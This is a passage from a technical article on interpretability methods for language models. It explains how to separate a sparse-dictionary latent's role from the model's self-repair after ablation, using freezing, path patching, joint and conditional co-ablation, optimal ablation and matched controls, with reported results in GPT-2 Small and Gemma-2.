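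The reply therefore depends on how much the fraction varies, as Rushing and Nanda acknowledge. They say that repair can be complete or excessive in some situations, and that differences between components could move borderline ones into or out of a circuit. The problem would be worse if repair were strongest for the most important components, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation.

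Rankings of attention heads do change with the test used. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by ablation and by restoration. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 Small when the paired prompts differed by one word, but only 0.15 on a version of the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Medium. This doesn't refute the reply, because the correlation covers all heads, and most of the reshuffling may be among heads that hardly matter.

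The first half of the reply looks plausible for latents. In Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues measured mean drops at least ten times the median, which suggests that a few latents have much larger effects than the others. The second half is harder to support. Nobody has measured how the repaired fraction varies across latents, and there is reason to expect it to vary with content, because later heads may be able to recompute an answer but not recover a lost cue.

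Ablating dictionary latents raises problems that ablating attention heads does not. In some models, Delisle and Tan's broken cancellations dominate the top of the ranking, so the heavy tail can be partly an artifact. A dictionary can also spread a concept worth 3.0 logits across ten latents that fire together. Each latent may then contribute only 0.3 and fall below the cutoff, even with no repair.

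Mueller objects to the idea that missing a few components is acceptable. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and single ablations would then consistently miss those kinds. This is probably acceptable for a researcher who wants the strongest few latents on a prompt, but not for one who wants to show that a model does not use some piece of information, since that information may be stored redundantly.

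## Experiments that separate a latent's role from the response to its removal

To find out what a latent did in the clean run, an experimenter has to block part of the model's response to the ablation and see how the result changes. Researchers developed most of these controls on attention heads, but they also work on latents because ablating a latent just subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the residual stream.

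### Freezing everything later

The experimenter records the output of every later head and MLP in the clean run, along with the final normalization scale, then subtracts the latent in a second run while replaying the recorded values. No later component can respond, so the logit falls by exactly the latent's direct effect. The decoder-to-logit formula gives the same number without a second run, so this experiment is mainly a check on the code. If the two numbers differ, some component is still responding.

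The difference between the frozen run and plain ablation is the self-repair. Gupta and colleagues call the frozen result the "no-response baseline".

Freezing all downstream components also stops them from passing on the latent's effect, so a latent that fires only on an earlier token has a frozen effect of zero at the answer position. A small frozen effect therefore shows only that the latent has little direct effect on the logit.

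A milder version freezes only the normalization scale and lets every head and MLP respond. The difference between its result and that of plain ablation is the compensation that comes from dividing by a smaller scale. Before using the recorded scales in ablated runs, *Conditional Co-Ablation* replayed them in an intact run and checked that the logits stayed within 0.001 of the originals.

The result depends on which normalization scales the experimenter freezes. Freezing only the final scale isolates the effect of the last division. Freezing all of them also changes the inputs to later attention heads and MLPs, so the difference from plain ablation includes changes in their outputs. Neither method suits nullspace latents, because they act through the scale.

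### Removing the latent from selected readers

In *path patching*, the experimenter removes the latent only from the input of one chosen component. Suppose a later head $h$ reads the stream $r$ in the clean run. The experimenter gives it $r - f_i d_i$ instead, while every other component still receives the original. The change in the logit is the effect of the latent through $h$:

$$\text{effect through } h = Y\big(h(r - f_i d_i)\big) - Y\big(h(r)\big)$$

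The experimenter can let components after $h$ respond to its new output to measure the total effect of that output, or freeze them to measure only the direct effect. If $h$ is an attention head, the experimenter can also subtract the latent from only the query, key or value input. This shows whether the latent affects which positions the head attends to or what it copies from them.

Path patching is a good test for erasers, which read the signal they counteract, and it worked for the copy-suppression heads that Gupta and colleagues studied. It barely affected the backup heads, so a researcher using only this method could have concluded that they don't compensate. Path patching finds only components that read the latent directly. Removing the latent from the inputs of groups of readers can reveal a route through an intermediate component, but this requires many more runs.

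Another problem is that the chosen reader receives a stream without the latent but with everything that earlier components computed from the latent, a combination that neither the clean run nor an ordinary ablation produces. The effects through separate readers also needn't add up to the total effect, since two readers may supply the same thing.

### Freezing one suspected compensator

A more targeted experiment ablates the latent, lets the model respond, and prevents only one suspected component from joining in. With $m$ for the chosen measure of the output, such as the right answer's lead, the repair carried by unit $u$ is

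$$\text{repair}(u) = m(\text{latent ablated}) - m(\text{latent ablated},\ u \text{ frozen})$$

A positive value means that the ablation would have degraded the model's output more if $u$ had kept its clean-run output. If $u$ is a latent in a later layer, freezing it means holding its activation at its clean-run value.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* applies this to the name movers of GPT-2 Small. On its Mary-and-John prompts, the correct name leads by 2.57 logits, and the three name movers directly contribute 2.52. Removing them lowers the lead by only 0.28, while the combined contribution of the eight known backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their clean outputs then lowers the lead by another 0.57 logits.

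This is about half of the 1.11 logits that the backups had added. Other components probably responded more once the backups couldn't. The model's remaining 133 heads were able to respond, since their combined contribution to the right name went from −0.77 logits to +0.39, a change about as large as that of the backups. So the repair measured for one unit isn't that unit's share of the total, and the values for several units don't have to add up to the total.

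Freezing an eraser also lowers the lead, so a large value doesn't show take-over either. One set of eight heads, chosen because their direct contributions rose the most, repeatedly included the copy-suppression head L10H7. Freezing that set lowered the lead by 1.62 logits, far more than freezing the known backups did.

Freezing needs its own control, because holding any component at an outdated value can do harm. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27 logits (standard deviation 0.37). Gupta and colleagues use a better control, freezing heads that hardly responded to the ablation.

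### Removing the latent and its backups together

An experimenter can also ablate the latent and a candidate backup in the same run. If the two act independently, the drop from ablating both should be about the sum of the drops from ablating each alone. A much larger drop means that each one's importance depends on whether the other is present.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 Small | Drop in the right name's lead (logits) |
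|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.28 |
| 8 known backups | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 1.30 |

The joint drop is more than twice the sum of the two group drops. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports roughly additive effects for random sets of the same size. The model keeps about half of its lead even with all eleven heads removed, so the known backups aren't the only source of support.

Joint ablation can distinguish a backup from an eraser. For example, a latent might add 2.0 to a logit, yet ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. If a backup made up the difference, ablating the latent and the backup together lowers the logit by the full 2.0. If an eraser had been subtracting 1.8, ablating the latent and the eraser together lowers the logit by only 0.2, because it removes both the +2.0 and the −1.8.

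It can't separate a backup from a duplicate. Two interchangeable latents also produce a large joint drop. Freezing resolves this. A duplicate was already active in the clean run, so holding it at its clean value changes nothing, whereas freezing a backup removes the response. (If the candidate is a later latent that was silent in the clean run, freezing and ablating it are the same operation.)

Removing two components together can also cause a larger drop because it disturbs the residual stream more than removing either one alone. A model may work with either component removed but fail with both removed, even if neither backs up the other.

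### Conditional co-ablation

Joint ablation requires a candidate backup component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) introduced a method of the same name for searching for one. The experimenter chooses a *primary set* of components $S$, removes it, and looks for other components whose importance grows as a result.

For each candidate $u$, the method compares two ablation effects. One is the change in the logits $z$ when the experimenter ablates $u$ in the intact model. The other is the change when the experimenter ablates $u$ in a model that already lacks $S$. The score is the growth in size from the first to the second:

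$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z - z_u)$$

The subscripts list what is missing from the run. To measure the size of a change $v$ in the logits, the method takes its variance over the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability $p_t$ in the clean run:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_t p_t v_t$$

The measure is then averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change, which is right because it doesn't alter the probabilities. The experimenter doesn't need to know the correct answer to use the measure.

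A silent backup does little in the intact model and a lot once $S$ is ablated, so it gets a high score. A component that matters equally in both states gets zero. An eraser gets a negative score because it has nothing left to erase after the ablation, so removing it no longer matters. The subtraction in the formula matters because ranking the heads of GPT-2 Small by growth in importance puts a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 76% when ranking by importance in the damaged model alone.

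The ranking is good but imperfect, with four of the eight known backups in its top eight heads and about six in its top twenty. The benchmark is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified those backups by ablating the name movers. The paper therefore builds a second list of backups from clean-run behavior alone, made up of five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. The method scores even higher on this list, at 98%.

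The result depends on removing the correct primary set. With that set as $S$, a known backup outranked another head 94% of the time. Adding four unrelated heads to the set lowered the figure to 74%. The experimenters also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how much they changed the output. With those sets as $S$, the figure was only 40%.

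### Checking the scores against freezing

To test whether components with high scores produce the repair, the experimenters calculated the frozen-unit measure for every candidate head on separate prompts and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by score. They did this for four primary sets in GPT-2 Small, each with three prompt templates.

| Primary set | Mean rank correlation between score and measured repair |
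|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.20 |
| Induction heads | 0.19 |
| Heads that steer attention away from the repeated name | 0.07 |
| Heads that detect a repeated token | 0.03 |

The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, with an overall mean of 0.12 and a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.20. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents this as evidence that the score tracks repair across mechanisms, but the correlation is too weak for the score to predict much about any particular head.

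Part of the weakness may come from the measures. An eraser that relaxes after the ablation has a negative score even though its repair is positive, and a duplicate has zero repair despite its positive score. The paper's proof that clean-run measurements can miss a backup uses a unit of this kind. The removal doesn't change the unit's activation, only how later components depend on it, so freezing the unit would show no repair.

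The top heads do better as a group. Freezing the eight highest-scoring heads after removing the name movers caused a loss of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.03 for the top eight by importance in the damaged model.

The experimenters also used the method to fill gaps in a known circuit. A complete circuit should respond to the loss of the name movers as the full model does. Without backups, the circuit's drop differed from the full model's by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight top-scoring heads reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. Heads chosen for their importance in the damaged model reduced it further, to 0.18, but they matched the effect of removing the known backups less well. A small difference in the total drop therefore doesn't guarantee that the circuit contains the right heads.

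The wider test had eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, continue repeated sequences of random tokens. The experimenters removed each model's four strongest induction heads plus ten heads that the method selected, and measured how far the probability of the right token fell. In every model, removing the selected heads lowered that probability more than removing ten random ones, by a factor of 1.9 in Pythia-160M up to 22 in Qwen2.5-7B.

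That shows the selected heads matter, but it's weaker evidence for the method. Compared with conditional co-ablation, ranking heads by single ablation did more damage in three of the eight models, and the better of two gradient methods did slightly better on average. No one has labeled the backups in these models, so more damage doesn't necessarily mean better candidates. The strong evidence for conditional scoring still comes from one circuit in GPT-2 Small.

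### Thousands of candidates

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tests attention heads, plus a brief check on groups of MLP neurons. Moving to latents changes the problem in several ways.

Computing time grows with the number of candidates, because each one requires two ablated runs. Testing the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU. At the same speed, a dictionary of 65,000 latents would take more than six hours, and every later layer has its own dictionary. But most latents are inactive on any given prompt, and ablating an inactive latent does nothing, so the experimenter can skip those that are inactive in both the clean run and the run without the primary latent. Checking both runs is important because a backup may be inactive until the primary latent is removed.

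False positives are harder to deal with. If a true backup outranks 94% of the other candidates, about 8 of 133 other heads rank above it. Among 65,000 latents, nearly 4,000 would rank above it at the same rate. An experimenter would probably do better to find the responding heads and MLPs first and then search only the latents those components read or write.

Gradients can reduce the computation this search needs. The experimenter multiplies each candidate's activation by the gradient of the answer's lead, once in the intact model and once in the damaged one, and takes the difference. This scores every latent with one forward and one backward pass per state. On the heads of GPT-2 Small, two versions of this shortcut ranked a known backup above another head 91% and 94% of the time, almost as often as the full method. Guo and colleagues found that gradients usually predict the sign of a single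 latent's ablation effect, so they are suitable for making a shortlist. The experimenter should still ablate the latents on the shortlist, since a gradient can miss a neuron that switches off only after a large change.

The shortcut also measures only effects on the chosen answer. In an artificial test in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, gradients taken in the damaged state identified planted backups 95% of the time when most of the backups' effect was on that answer, but 59% of the time when only a tenth of their effect was. The full method stayed at 90% because it uses every logit.

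Choosing the primary set is also harder with latents. The three name movers were a known group, but an experimenter has to find which latents carry the content together before removing them all at once.

### When kinds of ablation disagree

All of these controls depend on the initial removal being reasonable. In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a researcher trained a dictionary of about 16,000 latents on the residual stream after layer 12. One latent responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find out which head drives it, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time and measured the latent's activation.

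| Head | Latent's change under zero ablation | Latent's change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the main source of the latent's activity under zero ablation, but under mean ablation it doesn't support the latent at all. The choice of method didn't always matter, since ablating head 6 reduced a different latent's activity by about 30% under both methods. The experiment covers one layer of one model, so the percentages may not be typical.

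Self-repair by later layers can't explain why the two ablations disagree, because the latent reads the stream at the end of the same layer. A head's output consists of an average part, which is the same on every prompt, and a part that varies. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Head 3 may shift the latent's activation by a constant amount without carrying information about whether a word has been repeated. Alternatively, setting the head's output to zero may have produced a state that the model doesn't normally encounter. The researcher favored the second explanation.

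Mean ablation may also be wrong, because the average came from prompts that all contain a repetition and may have preserved some of the signal that the head provides.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can do harm. It can remove information about the input, which the paper calls *deletion*, or insert false information, which it calls *spoofing*. Spoofing can, for instance, make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or contradict information from other components. Researchers measuring a component's importance are interested in deletion. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete the same information, because their replacement values don't depend on the prompt, so any difference in the damage they do must come from spoofing.

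Their solution is to use the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M(x,a)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference between them. There is no formula for $a^*$, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

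One study compared ablation methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, using the Mary-and-John task. For the typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, which replaces the component's value with the constant that does the least damage. Resample ablation did nearly six times as much and mean ablation three times. The methods also ranked the components differently. A common reference method replaces a component's value with the one it takes on the same sentence with different names. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with that of optimal ablation but only 0.59 with that of zero ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit needs more components to perform well with zero ablation.

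Optimal ablation reduces spoofing but does not remove self-repair. Later components can still respond while the constant is being optimized, so the best constant may be one that triggers helpful compensation. If anything, this makes a small effect harder to interpret.

Zero is already a normal value for a sparse latent, and on ordinary text the best constant replacement is probably close to it. But on a narrow task, a latent might have an activation of 8 on every prompt in the test set. The best constant and the mean are then both 8, so replacing the activation with either one changes nothing, even if the model would fail without the latent. The test set therefore has to include prompts where the latent's concept is absent. Varying the replacement value in steps, as Ahmad and colleagues do for neurons, avoids relying on a single value.

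Comparing two states of the model is less sensitive to the choice of replacement than single ablation is. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that its score ranked a known backup above another head 94 to 97% of the time across zero, mean, resample and random-noise replacement, compared with 60 to 75% for single ablation.

### Matched controls

An ablation may cause damage simply because it changes the residual stream. To test this, experimenters can ablate other latents that are active about as often and as strongly. Hoang and colleagues did this in Gemma-2-2B for groups of latents that are nearly always active on a given prompt-based task. For each group, they drew 20 control groups of the same size, matched on firing frequency and average activation. They kept the reconstruction error in place and tested only prompts that the intact model answered correctly.

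| Task and dictionary | Latents removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy with matched latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the label for a set of words, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying an invented rule, nested BatchTopK | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |
| Copying a word, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |

Removing the selected group of latents hurt performance more than removing its controls in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary, although the difference was sometimes small. In the word-copying task, removing the selected latents lowered performance by 4.3 points, while removing five matched latents lowered it by 1.7 points on average. Hoang and colleagues point out that the result doesn't show that each latent in a group is necessary.

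Matching on frequency is important because a latent that rarely fires can't do much damage on average. Matching on activation approximately equalizes the length of the subtracted vector, as long as the decoder vectors have similar lengths. But length is a poor guide to effect. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the beginning of a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey, ablating one latent raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. Another latent, whose removal changed the stream four times as much, made almost no difference. (They chose this example after seeing the overall results.)

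A matched latent can also differ in how much its vector overlaps with the rest of the stream, which affects the normalization scale. Controls drawn from ordinary latents won't reveal broken cancellation of the kind Delisle and Tan found, because few ordinary latents have a large partner to cancel.

The best controls for a claim about self-repair also match the latent's direct effect. If head A compensates when a latent that supports "Tokyo" is removed, the matching control is to remove other latents that support "Tokyo" by a similar amount. If head A responds equally to all of these removals, it is responding to the weaker prediction of "Tokyo" and isn't a backup for this latent in particular.

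### One latent through the whole sequence

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Japan is" with "Tokyo", and a middle-layer latent fires on "is". The numbers here are invented. In the clean run, "Tokyo" leads "Osaka" by 4.0 logits, and the latent directly contributes 1.5 of them.

The experimenter first applies a probe for the answer "Tokyo" at the ablated layer. Subtracting the latent's contribution lowers the probe's score from 10 to 1, so the other latents and the reconstruction error hold little of that content. The latent is inactive on a matched prompt about France, so setting it to zero gives it the same value it has on that prompt.

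| Run | Lead of "Tokyo" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Latent ablated | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Latent ablated, final scale frozen | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Latent ablated, everything later frozen | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Latent ablated, head A frozen | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Latent ablated, neuron B frozen | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Latent ablated, A and B frozen | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Head A ablated alone | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Latent and head A ablated | 2.9 | 1.1 |

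Self-repair is 1.1 logits, and normalization accounts for 0.1 of that. The experimenter traces the other 1.0 to specific components by comparing each component's contribution before and after the ablation. Head A's contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.8 because it is taking over the latent's role, while neuron B's goes from −0.5 to −0.2 because it is erasing less.

Freezing confirms that head A and neuron B both contribute to self-repair. The effect is 0.6 when only A is frozen, 0.2 when only B is frozen, and 1.0 when both are, because each compensates a little more when the other can't. Ablating the latent and head A together causes a drop of 1.1, more than twice the sum of their separate drops. Path patching shows that neuron B responds to the latent directly. Head A barely responds when the latent is removed from its input alone, so its response must depend on something between the latent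 and the head.

Finally, the experimenter ablates 20 other latents with similar activation, frequency and direct effect on "Tokyo". Head A responds to most of these ablations by about 0.2, compared with 0.7 for the original latent. Some of the head's response is therefore general, but most is specific to the information the original latent carries.

The latent supplied 1.5 logits of the lead. It also caused neuron B to subtract 0.3, so its net contribution was 1.2, three times what plain ablation shows. But the experimenter can't conclude that the model needs the latent to answer "Tokyo", because "Tokyo" still leads comfortably in every run.

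In the table below, the frozen effect is the drop when the experimenter ablates the latent and freezes the suspected later unit. The joint effect is the drop when the experimenter ablates both. Each claim holds only for the prompts tested, and only if matched controls don't show the same pattern.

| Direct effect | Total effect | Frozen effect | Joint effect | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
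| Large | Large | Same as total | Sum of the separate drops | The output depends on the latent, and the tested unit doesn't compensate for it |
| Large | Small | Large | Large | The latent supplied part of the logit, and the unit takes over when it is missing |
| Large | Small | Large | Small | The latent and the unit that opposes it contribute little together |
| Large | Small | Small | Small | Something compensates or erases, but not the unit tested |
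| Small | Large | Near zero | Same as total | The output depends on the latent through the unit, which acts as a relay |
| Small | Small | Large | Large | The latent contributed through other components, and the unit makes up for its loss |
| Small | Small | Small | Large | The output needs the latent or the unit, but not both |
| Small | Small | Small | Small | No dependence found with the units tested, which doesn't show that the latent is unused |
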